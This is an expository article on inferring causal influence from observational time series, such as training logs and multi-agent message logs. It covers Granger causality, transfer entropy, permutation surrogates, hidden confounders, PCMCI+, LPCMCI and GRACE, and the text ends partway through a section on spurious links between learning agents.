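# Inferring causal influence in AI training and agent behaviour from observational data

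## How prediction is used to test for influence

Causal inference from observational data is the attempt to work out what influences what in a system from records of its behaviour, without changing the system. Economists have long had to work this way because they cannot rerun an economy. AI researchers can often repeat a training run, but a large one costs too much to repeat for every hypothesis, and a conversation among deployed agents happens only once. They do have a great many records, so they have adopted two statistical tools, Granger causality from econometrics and transfer entropy from physics. Both rest on the idea that if X influences Y, X's past should help to predict Y.

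A language model learns by adjusting its weights over many thousands of small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts its training text. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which shows how much, and in which direction, a change in each weight would change the loss. In a typical case, an engineer reads the log and sees that the overall size of the gradient rose at step 41,200 and the loss jumped at step 41,230. The engineer wants to know whether the larger gradient caused the jump.

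The large gradient could have caused the jump in loss, because a large gradient produces a large adjustment, which can leave the model worse than before. But a stretch of corrupted text could also have enlarged the gradient and damaged the model a little later. The corrupted text would then be a hidden common cause, an unmeasured variable that affects two measured ones and so makes them look linked. The log might look the same either way. To find out, the engineer could go back to a saved copy of the model from step 41,000, cap the size of the gradient, train again on the same text and see whether the loss still jumps. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and observing what follows, instead of watching it vary. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines its subject as the study of what interventions lead to.

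The records can come from training, from a finished model reading text, or from AI agents. Training logs hold the loss, the size of the gradient and other quantities at every step or every few steps. Checkpoints (saved copies of a model at one point in its training) let researchers later measure things that weren't logged. When a finished model reads a text, its units and layers produce numbers called activations at each word or piece of a word, and position in the text takes the place of clock time. The logs of AI agents, which are models that act with some independence and often write to one another, show who did or said what, and when. To prepare messages for statistical analysis, a researcher might count them per minute or sort them into categories such as "agrees" and "objects".

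In each case the result is a set of time series, each made up of ordered measurements of one quantity. A lag is the number of steps by which one measurement precedes another, so in the gradient case the lag is 30. The spacing of the measurements limits which lags can be detected. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, the paper behind the Granger causality test, pointed out that if X influences Y one time unit later but the measurements are two units apart, X and Y will seem to change at the same time. Measurements too far apart can even make a one-way influence look like feedback. Any analysis that uses checkpoints saved every thousand steps has this problem.

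Both tools, in their standard form, also assume stationarity, meaning that the statistical behaviour of a series (its average, its spread, the way each value depends on earlier ones) does not change over the period analysed. The loss in a training run violates this assumption, since it falls for most of the run. Two series that both drift tend to correlate whether or not anything connects them. EViews' *Granger Causality*, a page in the manual of a statistics package, gives the example of a "superb positive correlation" between the British death rate and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. The usual remedy is to analyse the change from one step to the next instead of the level, or to keep to a window in which the series is roughly steady. Granger also noted that the influence itself may appear and disappear in a non-stationary system, as when a gradient matters early in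 training but not later, but he set this problem aside.

### The linear Granger test

X Granger-causes Y if X's past improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past gives. To test this, a researcher makes two forecasts of the same series and compares their errors. Let Y be the step-to-step change in the loss and X the size of the gradient, and suppose that two lags are enough. The first forecast, the restricted regression, uses Y's own past and nothing else:

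Y(t) = a₀ + a₁Y(t−1) + a₂Y(t−2) + e(t)

This is an autoregression, a regression of a series on its own earlier values. The method of least squares picks the coefficients that make the squared errors, summed over the whole record, as small as possible. The second forecast, the unrestricted regression, adds the past of X:

Y(t) = c₀ + c₁Y(t−1) + c₂Y(t−2) + b₁X(t−1) + b₂X(t−2) + u(t)

Both forecasts of Y have to include Y's own past, because most series are partly predictable from their earlier values. Otherwise, a gradient that merely moves along with the loss would seem to help predict it, even if the loss's past values predicted it just as well.

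The second regression can never fit worse than the first, because least squares could always set b₁ and b₂ to zero and get the first one back. Even random numbers in place of X would shrink the errors a little. What matters is whether they shrink by more than chance would explain, and the F-statistic measures this. Write S₀ for the sum of squared errors of the restricted regression, S₁ for that of the unrestricted one, q for the number of X lags added, n for the number of usable observations and k for the number of coefficients in the unrestricted regression. An online econometrics course gives the formula in its chapter *Granger Causality*:

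F = [(S₀ − S₁) / q] ÷ [S₁ / (n − k)]

The numerator is the improvement per added lag. The denominator is the average squared error, adjusted for the number of coefficients fitted.

Suppose S₀ is 120 and S₁ is 100, with two lags tested, 105 usable observations and five coefficients. The improvement is 20, or 10 per lag. The denominator is S₁ divided by 105 − 5, which is 1, so F = 10. If X's past were useless and the errors behaved like independent, normally distributed noise, F would exceed about 3.1 only 5% of the time and would reach 10 about 0.01% of the time. The researcher therefore concludes that X Granger-causes Y. The researcher then swaps the two series and repeats the test, since the loss may also help to predict the gradient. Granger called influence in both directions "feedback".

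A significant F need not mean a large effect. In the example, X's past removes a sixth of the squared error, which is a lot, but with 10,005 observations instead of 105, an improvement of about 0.06% would pass the 5% threshold. Training logs are often at least that long, so it helps to check how much the forecast improves as well as whether the result is significant. Testing many pairs also produces false positives. Twenty series make 380 ordered pairs, and at the 5% level about 19 of them would be expected to pass by chance even if no series influenced another.

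The choice of lag length can decide the result. With too few lags of Y, the restricted regression misses some of Y's dependence on its own past, which may then be mistaken for influence from X. Too many lags add unnecessary coefficients to estimate from the same data, making a real influence harder to detect. Researchers commonly try several lengths and keep the one with the best score on an information criterion, a formula that rewards fit and penalises each extra coefficient. They can also fit the models on part of the record and test their forecasts on the rest, which guards against overfitting to the peculiarities of one run. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), who studied whether advertising drives consumption or the reverse, preferred this kind of evidence.

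Researchers can condition on a third series Z that might drive both X and Y, but only if they have measured it. They add Z's past to both regressions, so X's past has to improve a forecast of Y that already uses Z's past.

### Transfer entropy

A linear regression can detect only influences that are roughly linear. If the loss tends to jump when the gradient is either unusually large or unusually small, the two effects may cancel, leaving the coefficients on X near zero. Linear regression is also a poor fit for categories, since a straight line through "agrees" and "objects" makes little sense. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, judged definitions based on linear predictors inadequate for discrete data and replaced them with conditional independence. Under his definition, X does not cause Y if Y is independent of X's past given Y's own past.

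Transfer entropy measures how far a system departs from that independence. The physicist Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced it in 2000. Entropy, written H, is the average number of bits needed to specify an outcome, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin with two heads has none. H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains about A once B is known. With one lag, the transfer entropy from X to Y is

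T(X→Y) = H(Y(t+1) | Y(t)) − H(Y(t+1) | Y(t), X(t))

or, in words, the uncertainty about Y's next value given Y's present one, minus the uncertainty that remains when X's present value is known as well. Information theorists write the same quantity as I(Y(t+1); X(t) | Y(t)) and call it a conditional mutual information, as the review *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) notes. Longer histories can take the place of Y(t) and X(t). For Y the history should be as long as the data allow, according to *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008), because whatever part of Y's own memory the formula leaves out may pass for a transfer from X.

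Here is the smallest useful example. X is a fair coin, tossed afresh at every step. Y copies X's last value with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. Y's present value gives no help in predicting its next one, so the first term is a full bit. Someone who also knows X's present value can predict Y's next value correctly nine times out of ten. The uncertainty that remains is that of a 90/10 coin:

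−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. In the other direction, both terms equal 1 bit because neither Y nor earlier tosses help predict the next toss of a fair coin, so the transfer entropy is zero. In this simple system, transfer entropy shows the direction of copying from observation alone.

Mutual information with a time delay would have given the same answer here, since neither series has memory. Schreiber proposed transfer entropy because real series do have memory. He simulated a lattice of 100 cells, each receiving input only from the neighbour on one side. At one coupling strength, the lattice settled into a regular alternation. Two neighbouring cells then shared exactly 1 bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy was zero because no new information was passing between them. Transfer entropy against the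 direction of the coupling was consistent with zero at every strength he tried. In recordings from a sleeping patient with apnoea, he found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than the reverse, but cautioned that both could be responding to a common outside trigger.

Some critics dispute that transfer entropy measures a flow of information. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that it can attribute to a single source an influence that does not belong to any one source. For example, let X again be a fair coin, and let Y's next value be the exclusive-or of the current values of X and Y, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Neither X nor Y alone helps predict Y's next value, but together they determine it, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is a full bit. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether X affects Y, but it is a reason not to interpret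 the number of bits as an amount of information that moved from X to Y.

The linear test and transfer entropy are equivalent when the series are jointly Gaussian, meaning that their values together follow a normal distribution. The usual measure of Granger causality is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the restricted regression's error variance to the unrestricted one's. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) proves that for such series this measure is exactly twice the transfer entropy. This is because the entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance, so a difference of entropies can be written in terms of a ratio of error variances. In the regression example, the Granger measure is ln(120/100), or about 0.18, so the transfer entropy is about 0.09 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms),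 or 0.13 bits.

For Gaussian data, linear regressions capture everything that transfer entropy would, and *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) concludes that nonlinear extensions add nothing. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) describes a penalty from correlation that applies to both measures. When X and Y move closely together, Y's own past already contains most of what X could add, so a real influence can yield a small value. For non-Gaussian data, Barnett and colleagues report that a nonzero Granger value still implies a nonzero transfer entropy. The reverse can fail, as in the exclusive-or case, where transfer entropy is nonzero but a linear regression finds nothing.

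### Permutation surrogates

Estimating transfer entropy from a finite record is harder than fitting a regression. If each of two agents chooses among ten actions and the researcher wants three steps of history for both, there are ten million combinations to count. Continuous measurements must first be binned or smoothed, and Barnett and colleagues warn that crude binning often fails to converge on the right answer. The estimates are also biased. By the usual large-sample approximation, 200 steps of the coin example give an average estimate of about 0.007 bits from Y back to X, where the true value is zero.

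So an estimate needs a threshold. In 2009 Barnett and his co-authors knew of no general formula for one, though *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (2012) later tied the measure to a standard family of test statistics. Researchers commonly use a surrogate test, which compares the estimate with values computed from data in which the suspected link has been removed. They leave Y as recorded, which preserves its dependence on its own past, and shuffle the order of X's values at random, which destroys any relation between X at one moment and Y at the next. Then they compute the transfer entropy again. Doing this 999 times gives the range of values that chance alone produces. If r of them are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (r + 1) / 1,000. In the coin example with 200 steps, about one shuffle in twenty would exceed 0.022 bits, and none would come close to the 0.53 bits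 measured from X to Y.

The shuffling method matters because a full permutation destroys X's internal order as well as its link to Y. If X is a smooth series, such as a gradient size averaged over many steps, the shuffled versions are jagged noise, which appears related to Y by chance less often than another smooth series would. The significance threshold is then too low, and false links pass the test. Many researchers therefore shift all of X by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning, or shuffle it in long blocks. No version of the test can distinguish a direct link from one created by a hidden common cause. Both will look significant, because shuffling X breaks both.

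### Neural networks in place of the regressions

Neural networks can replace the linear regressions without changing the logic of the test. Tank and colleagues (2018) train a separate network to predict each series from the past of all of them. Training minimises the forecast error plus a penalty on the weights leading from each input series. The penalty groups these weights by series, so if a series contributes little to the forecast, all its weights are pushed to zero. Under this design, X does not Granger-cause Y if the network's forecast of Y does not depend on X's past. *Granger Causality Using Neural Networks* (Horváth, Sultan and Ombao, 2022) summarises and extends this work. In *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, Sultan and Ombao (2025) train one network on all the series together, then blank out the past of X and check whether the errors in forecasting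 Y grow, which is closer to the original test. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) train a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to forecast the series, and measure how sensitive each forecast is to each past input.

These networks can detect more forms of influence, but they don't provide an F distribution for setting a cut-off. Horváth et al. choose one by looking at the fitted values, and the transformer method keeps a set number of the strongest links for each series. Better forecasting also doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Wang, Wang and Huang prove that their method recovers the true graph of delayed influences, but only if no unmeasured variable creates false links, nothing acts within a single time step, the window covers every true lag and no two influences cancel exactly. The first assumption is the hardest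 to defend for a training run.

### What Granger claimed, and Pearl's objection

Granger first defined X as a cause of Y if the best forecast of Y from all the information in the universe is better than the best forecast from all of it except X. He called the appeal to all available information "completely unreal" and made the definition testable by limiting it to a chosen set of series and to linear forecasts, judged by the variance of their errors. He called this narrower version "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set". In the same paper, he wrote that a missing third series could produce "spurious causality", and he gave an example in which a series appears to be a cause only because it is a noisy measurement of the real one. The size of a gradient could easily be a noisy measurement of this kind. Granger still kept the word "causality". He relied on the principle that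 the future cannot cause the past, and he expected that a wider set of data would usually clear up results that contradicted common sense.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, distinguishes associational concepts, which can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, from causal concepts, which cannot. Collecting more data of the same kind does not change this. For example, the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases does not determine whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Pearl therefore writes P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y after someone has set X to x, and P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y in cases where X happened to equal x. Granger causality and transfer entropy are defined entirely from the joint distribution of the recorded series, so by Pearl's definition they are associational. They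 describe prediction, not the result of an intervention. Barnett and colleagues accept this in the paper that proves the two measures equivalent, writing that a system's physical causal structure can be identified unambiguously only by perturbing the system and observing what happens.

Some researchers dispute the separation between Granger causality and Pearl's causal model. *Linking Granger Causality and the Pearl Causal Model with Settable Systems* (2011) connects both to a common notion of direct causality within an extension of Pearl's framework. In *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach’s Principles*, Adedayo (2025) proposes a way to give Granger causality the causal foundation it lacks. Pearl had already argued in his survey that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observation cannot test. The theorem about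 transformers also depends on such assumptions, which are set out in advance.

If the size of the gradient Granger-causes the loss, and continues to do so in runs the engineer has not yet examined, the engineer can use it as a warning about 30 steps before a jump, whatever the reason for the link. Whether capping the gradient would prevent the jump depends on P(jump | do(cap)). To estimate that from the log alone, the engineer would have to assume that no common cause, such as the corrupted text, affected both the gradient and the loss.

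## What hidden common causes do to the tests

In the engineer's log, a stretch of corrupted text may have enlarged the gradient first and raised the loss later. A small artificial system shows how strong a false link this can produce. Let Z be white noise, a series of independent random values, with variance 1. Z affects X after one step and Y after two, while X and Y have no effect on each other:

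X(t) = Z(t−1) + e(t)

Y(t) = Z(t−2) + u(t)

The noise terms e and u are independent of everything else, and each has variance 1. A researcher records X and Y but not Z.

Y has a variance of 2, half of it from Z and half from u. Y's own past doesn't help to forecast it, because Y(t−1) contains Z(t−3), which is unrelated to Z(t−2). The restricted regression therefore leaves an error variance of 2. But X(t−1) contains Z(t−2), the very value that is about to reach Y. The covariance of X(t−1) and Y(t) is 1 and the variance of X is 2, so least squares gives X(t−1) a coefficient of 1/2, and the error variance drops to 1.5. With 200 observations, one lag of each series and an intercept, S₀ is about 400 and S₁ about 300:

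F = [(400 − 300) / 1] ÷ [300 / (200 − 3)] ≈ 66

The 5% threshold for F is about 3.9. The test detects no influence from Y to X, because Y's past contains only values of Z that X received earlier. The researcher therefore sees a strong one-way influence from X to Y. Transfer entropy gives the same result, at about 0.21 bits from X to Y and zero from Y to X. A longer record makes the problem worse, since F would be about 6,700 with 20,000 observations.

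In the recorded data, Y(t) averages 1 when X(t−1) happened to equal 2. If a researcher instead sets X(t−1) to 2, Y(t) averages 0, its overall average without intervention, because X does not appear in the equation for Y.

Measuring Z solves the problem if both regressions include Z(t−1) and Z(t−2). The error variance is then 1 with or without X's past, and F falls to around 1, its usual value when a series contributes nothing. With Z(t−1) alone, F stays at about 65. A noisy measurement of Z helps only partly. If the log holds Z plus noise of equal variance, F is still about 24.

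The direction of the false link depends only on which series Z reaches first. If Z were white noise and reached both series at the same step, X's past would add nothing to the forecast of Y. But many real causes persist from one step to the next. Suppose Z has the same variance but a correlation of 0.9 between successive values, and affects X and Y at the same time. With one lag, X's past then cuts the error variance for Y from about 1.60 to 1.46, and Y's past does the same for X, so the test shows feedback even though neither series affects the other.

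There are several plausible candidates for Z in AI records. Most training runs follow a learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments to the weights should be at each step. A change in the learning rate can affect the gradient, the size of the weights and the loss, each after its own delay. The data order can act as the corrupted text did, since a run of unusual documents may disturb several logged quantities one after another. The training step stands for everything that accumulates during training, though it is not itself a physical cause. Many logged quantities drift with it, much as separate learning agents drift together when they follow the same exploration schedule. Among agents working in parallel, Z could be a shared prompt or tool output, such as a search result. If agent A replies two seconds after the result arrives and agent B replies after five, A's messages will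 help to predict B's even if B never reads them.

Some common causes are easy to record but still hard to deal with. The log usually contains the learning rate, but within one run the learning rate is a fixed function of the step, so a researcher cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that changes smoothly during training. If the researcher has kept the data order, they can look up the text used at any step, but they must still guess which property of the text matters.

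### When a Granger link does correspond to a direct effect

A Granger link corresponds to a direct effect if no hidden common cause creates it, the regressions contain the right lags, the measurements are frequent enough, and the analysis includes every effect that acts within a single step. These conditions are close to the assumptions of the transformer theorem by Wang and colleagues. Some hidden variables do not violate these conditions. One that affects only Y, for example, just makes Y noisier.

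Wrong lags can hide a real link. If X is white noise and affects Y after five steps, a test with two lags will find nothing. Wrong lags can also leave a false link in place, as when the regression included Z(t−1) but not Z(t−2). When some variables are hidden, a longer window can remove links that lie wholly inside the shorter one, even with unlimited data. For this reason, Gerhardus and Runge treat the maximum lag more as a choice about the analysis than as a setting to tune (*High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*, 2020).

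Slow sampling can hide a real influence. Let X be white noise again, and let Y(t) equal X(t−1) plus noise. A log that keeps every second step contains the even-numbered values of Y but none of the odd-numbered values of X that produced them, so the influence leaves no trace. Averaging can create a link that runs backwards. Suppose that X has some memory and the log stores averages over two steps. Knowing the more recent of the two values in X's last average would help to forecast X. Y's last average carries a trace of the older value, so it helps to separate the two. Y's past therefore improves the forecast of X, although Y has no effect on X. Finally, if X affects Y and Y affects X back between two measurements, each is a cause of the other within one recorded step. *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders* (Reiser, 2022) points out that many methods assume influence does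 not run in a circle within a step.

Effects within a single step can produce false direct links even when every variable is in the log. Suppose X affects M one step later, and M affects Y immediately. The regression for Y(t) contains M(t−1) but not M(t), so X(t−1) still improves the forecast, which the test counts as a direct link from X to Y. Training logs contain many such effects because the program computes the loss and the gradient from the same batch of text and writes both on the same line.

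A test can also make the opposite error and miss a real influence when two paths cancel. Runge (2020), in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, constructs a case in which one variable affects another through a chain, adding 0.75 to their covariance, while a common cause subtracts exactly 0.75, so a simple test of the pair finds nothing. Wang and colleagues treat exact cancellation as negligible because, in linear Gaussian systems, randomly drawn coefficients produce it with probability zero. With a few hundred observations, however, an influence that is nearly cancelled is just as hard to detect.

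### Mediators and common effects

Conditioning on Z removed a false link in the first example, but it can also remove a real one. Let X be white noise, let Z(t) equal X(t−1) plus noise, and let Y(t) equal Z(t−1) plus noise, with X and each noise term again having variance 1. Z is now a mediator, a variable through which X affects Y. Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit two steps later, and including X's past in the regression for Y cuts the error variance from 3 to 2. Once Z's past is also included, X's past does not reduce the error any further. In a training run, X might be the size of the gradient, Z the size of the resulting adjustment to the weights, and Y the loss. An engineer who included the adjustment in the regressions could find no link from gradient to loss and decide against capping the gradient, even though a cap might have worked.

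To learn whether X affects Y by some route other than Z, the researcher includes Z. To learn what setting X would do to Y overall, the researcher includes Z if it is a common cause and leaves it out if it is a mediator. The correlations alone don't show which one Z is because, as Reiser sets out, X and Y are dependent in both cases and become independent given Z. Time order can show which it is if the measurements are fine enough, because a common cause comes before X and a mediator comes after.

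Conditioning on a common effect of two independent variables creates a correlation between them. Suppose that two agents work independently, each makes an error in half of its tasks, and a monitoring system saves the record of a task only if at least one of them erred. In the saved records, agent B always erred when agent A did not, and erred half the time when A did. The errors are therefore negatively correlated, though neither agent affects the other. Including a common effect in a regression introduces the same bias. If X and Y are independent with variance 1, and C is their sum plus independent noise of variance 1, the correlation between X and Y given C is −0.5.

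Adding every available series to the regression is not always safe. Past values are less risky to include than values from the same step, because they can't be effects of Y(t). Runge notes that if a test of a lagged link conditions on the entire past, and nothing is hidden, the only indirect links left run through variables that affect Y within the same step. Removing those links requires conditioning on same-step variables, some of which may be effects of Y. Hidden variables make past values risky too. If one hidden variable affects both X and a third series W, and another affects both W and Y, including W's past can create a non-causal association between X and Y.

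### How PCMCI+ chooses what to condition on

Conditioning on the entire past also weakens the test. Twenty series with fifty lags each give a thousand past values, and a test that conditions on all of them has little chance of detecting a real effect in a record of ordinary length. PCMCI+, the method in Runge's paper, searches for a small set of conditions that can replace the entire past. Its name combines the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter and Clark, with the "momentary conditional independence" test. It produces a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which.

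In its first phase, the method selects the relevant past of each variable:

1. For Y(t), it lists every past value of every series, up to a maximum lag, as a candidate.
2. It tests each candidate's relation to Y(t) with no conditions, drops those that show none, and ranks the rest by strength.
3. It tests each survivor again, conditioning on the strongest other candidate, then on the strongest two, and so on, dropping candidates and ranking the rest again after each round.
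4. It stops when each remaining candidate has passed a test that conditions on all the others.

In the first example, with Z measured, the two candidates left after the unconditional test for Y(t) are Z(t−2), which has a correlation of 0.71 with Y(t), and X(t−1), which has a correlation of 0.5. X(t−1) has no remaining relation to Y(t) given Z(t−2), so the method drops it. Z(t−2) still has a correlation of 0.58 with Y(t) given X(t−1), so the method keeps it.

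In the second phase, the method draws the lagged links that survived and connects every pair of variables within the same step. It then tests each link with the momentary conditional independence test. For a possible link from X(t−τ) to Y(t), where τ is the lag, the test conditions on three things:

- the selected past of Y(t), apart from X(t−τ) itself;
- the selected past of X(t−τ);
- some set of variables from the same step as Y(t) that still have a link to it, beginning with none and trying larger sets in turn.

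If X(t−τ) and Y(t) are independent under any of these sets, the method deletes the link.

The test also conditions on X's own past because of autocorrelation, the dependence of a series on its earlier values. When two series change slowly, most of each one's present value carries over from the previous step, which makes ordinary tests report links too often. Conditioning on both pasts makes the test compare roughly what was new in X at one moment with what was new in Y at another. Runge proves that for links within a step, at least in the initial round of tests, this makes a real effect stand out more than conditioning on one past alone. For lagged links it makes real effects somewhat harder to detect, which he accepts in exchange for fewer false ones.

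The last phase assigns directions to the links. Lagged links point forward in time. For links within a step, the method checks whether one variable is a common effect of two others. Suppose that X(t−1) affects M(t), M(t) and Y(t) are linked, and X(t−1) and Y(t) are not. If X(t−1) and Y(t) are independent without conditioning on M(t), then M(t) must be their common effect, and the arrow runs from Y(t) to M(t). If they become independent only after conditioning on M(t), the arrow runs from M(t) to Y(t). Where no such triple exists, the link stays undirected.

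Runge tested PCMCI+ on simulated linear systems with five variables, 500 time steps and strong autocorrelation. At a significance level of 1%, it found about 66% of the real lagged links. Its false-positive rate, the share of unlinked pairs that a test reports as linked, was 0.4%. In October 2026 he published a correction because the original first phase could stop too early and keep unnecessary candidates. With 20 variables and strong autocorrelation, the correction changed the final graph in up to 59% of simulations, but in the linear systems it changed no accuracy measure by more than 0.01.

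These results assume that the log contains every common cause. The proofs also require stationarity, a lag window that covers every true lag, no exact cancellations between linked variables, no measurement error, and no selection like that in the saved agent records. A training log may violate several of these assumptions. If Z is missing in the first example, X(t−1) is the only candidate cause of Y(t). It passes the momentary test with a correlation of 0.5, and PCMCI+ draws an arrow from X to Y. The same would happen with prices or messages if an unrecorded event had affected one before the other.

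In simulations, hidden common causes make the tests much less accurate. PCMCI, the earlier version that doesn't test for links within a step, does well if it receives all the common causes as inputs. In *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026), it finds 68.5% of the real links among three series under that condition, and only 4.5% of the links it reports are false. *CausalCompass* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, hides the common causes and varies their strength in nonlinear systems of ten variables. It scores methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a real link above an absent one. Guessing scores 50%. PCMCI's score fell from 77.8% with no hidden causes to 61.3% and then 55.8% as the hidden causes grew stronger. The score of a vector autoregression, the linear Granger approach applied to all series at once,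 fell from 83.3% to 59.8% and then 54.0%. PCMCI chooses its conditions more carefully, but with hidden causes it scored less than two points higher than the vector autoregression.

### LPCMCI and its undecided arrows

LPCMCI, Gerhardus and Runge's method, doesn't require the researcher to have measured every common cause. The L stands for "latent", or hidden. Its graph uses three main kinds of lagged link. An ordinary arrow, X → Y, means X affects Y, directly or through other variables. A two-headed arrow, X ↔ Y, means neither affects the other but they share a hidden common cause. An arrow with a circle at its tail, X ∘→ Y, means Y does not affect X, but leaves open whether X affects Y, the two share a hidden common cause, or both.

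With Z hidden, the first example gives X ∘→ Y. Time order rules out an effect of Y on X, but the two series can't otherwise show whether X affects Y or Z influences both. This result is correct, and more data would not improve it. *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control* (2022) notes that LPCMCI often cannot identify a single graph even with an unlimited sample.

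Memory in X can settle whether X affects Y. Suppose each value of X contains 0.9 times the previous one. X(t−2) then strongly affects X(t−1), so if X(t−1) affected Y(t), X(t−2) would also be related to Y(t). The two are unrelated, because only Z(t−2) affects Y(t), and it affects X only after t−2. LPCMCI can therefore rule out an effect of X on Y and draw X ↔ Y.

Like PCMCI+, the method starts with links between all variables and removes a link when a test finds its two variables conditionally independent. Unlike PCMCI+, it works out the arrows while it is still removing links. Once it identifies one variable as a cause of another, it adds that cause to the conditions of later tests. It excludes any variable found to cause neither member of the pair being tested, since that variable could be a common effect. It then restores all the links, keeps the causes it has found, and repeats the process,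 up to four times in Gerhardus and Runge's comparisons. A final pass removes false links between pairs in which neither variable affects the other. Gerhardus and Runge prove that with error-free tests the result is correct and as specific as the independence relations allow, provided that the system is stationary and has no exact cancellations, no selection and no circular influence within a step.

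The tests make errors in practice. In simulations from the paper that introduced LPCMCI, with 30% of the variables hidden and strong autocorrelation, LPCMCI found considerably more of the real links than SVAR-FCI, an older method that also allows for hidden causes. With variables that take only a few values, such as agents' messages sorted into types, it only matched the older methods and got worse with each repetition. On measurements from three Bavarian rivers, it correctly found that the Iller affects the Danube downstream and drew a two-headed arrow between the Iller and the Isar, which share the same weather. At some settings it also wrongly drew an arrow from the Isar to the Danube at Dillingen, which is upstream of where the two rivers meet.

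Reiser's results are less encouraging. He simulated 4,000 systems of eleven variables, hid three variables in each, and compared LPCMCI's output with the best graph that perfect tests could have given. He scored it by F1, which combines the share of reported links that are real (precision) with the share of real links that the method finds (recall). A perfect score is 1. LPCMCI scored 0.67 for links within a time step, while a procedure that decides at random scored 0.29. For lagged links, which matter for most questions about logs, LPCMCI scored only 0.38, and the random procedure again scored 0.29. These scores used a significance level of 0.26, which Reiser chose to get the best overall score and which is far looser than the usual 0.01 or 0.05.

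Allowing for hidden causes does not guarantee a better result than ignoring them. On nine families of simulated systems, *LUCID* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.355 for LPCMCI, which allows for hidden causes, and a slightly higher 0.376 for PCMCI+, which does not. LPCMCI found 67% of the real links, but only 23% of the links credited to it were real. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is a little unfair to LPCMCI, because it counts an undecided arrow, marked with a circle, as a claim that X affects Y. A researcher who treated those arrows as undecided would make fewer mistakes but also draw fewer conclusions.

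LPCMCI is also slow. *Temporal Latent Variable Structural Causal Model for Causal Discovery under External Interferences* (2025) calls it impractical above 25 variables, with runs taking more than a month. A training log with a separate series for every layer of a network can easily have more than 25 series. The researcher would then have to choose a few beforehand, and each series left out is another possible hidden cause.

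### Using differences between environments

Several records made under different conditions can sometimes be used to tell a hidden common cause from a real effect when a single record cannot. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity*, call these conditions environments. For AI systems, they might be training runs with different settings. Zhang and colleagues show that a false link stays the same in every environment if the hidden cause behaves the same way in all of them, so the older approach of trusting links that stay the same fails. Every rerun of the first example, for instance, would give X(t−1) a regression coefficient of about 1/2.

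Their method, GRACE, identifies causal links from effects that differ between environments. In a linear system, the apparent effect of X on Y in any environment is the sum of the real effect common to all environments, any change to that effect in this environment, and the contribution of hidden causes. Suppose an intervention changes how strongly X affects Y in a few environments. If the hidden contribution is the same in every environment, the apparent effect will differ only in those few. If interventions only ever alter links that exist, this difference proves that the link is real. GRACE does not require knowledge of which environments were altered, or how. It fits one set of effects shared by all environments, a few deviations in particular environments, and a set of hidden variables, with penalties that push small deviations to zero.

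For the linear case, Zhang and colleagues prove that the method identifies the altered environments if at least one but fewer than half are altered, and if the alterations are large enough to detect despite the penalty. With no alteration there is nothing to compare, and once half or more of the environments are altered, the method may identify the altered effect as the normal one. In a simulation with five environments, they reduced a real effect of 0.5 to 0.05 in one, two or three environments, and the method estimated the shared effect at 0.49, 0.36 and 0.07 respectively.

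On simulated linear data with five measured variables and one hidden one, GRACE reached an AUROC of 1.00, against 0.75 for LPCMCI and 0.67 for the Granger test. These data came from the same kind of model that GRACE fits, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other systems. German river records with a common upstream station removed are a better test. On those, GRACE scored 0.90, the best of the other methods 0.86, LPCMCI 0.57 and the Granger test 0.51.

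Two of GRACE's assumptions look doubtful for training runs. The first is that the hidden contribution is equal in all environments, but a change of settings may well alter the hidden cause. If the variance of Z in the first example rises from 1 to 4 in one run, the coefficient on X(t−1) rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in that run, and GRACE could report an effect that does not exist. The second is that the measured variables have no effect on the hidden ones. In training, the most important hidden variable is often the network's weights, which influence both the gradient and the loss, and every gradient then changes the weights. When Zhang and colleagues added feedback of this sort to their simulations, weak feedback did little harm, but at the strongest level they tried, GRACE's average precision across possible cut-offs fell to 0.32.

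## False links between learning agents that never met

Drift can create a false link even without a hidden common cause, as it did between the British death rate and Church of England marriages. Such links can appear in transfer entropy as well as in simple correlation.

Two independent binary series, X and Y, can appear linked if their behaviour changes at the same time. For example, both might be fair coins in the first half of a record and always 0 in the second. Within either half, X's present value doesn't help predict Y's next one, but it does if a researcher pools the whole record and looks at the moments when Y is 0. If X is 1 at such a moment, the moment must be in the first half, so Y has a 0.5 chance of being 1 next. If X is 0, the chance is only 0.1. This is because moments when both series are 0 make up an eighth of the record in the first half and half of it in the second, so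 four out of five of them come from the second half, where Y never changes.

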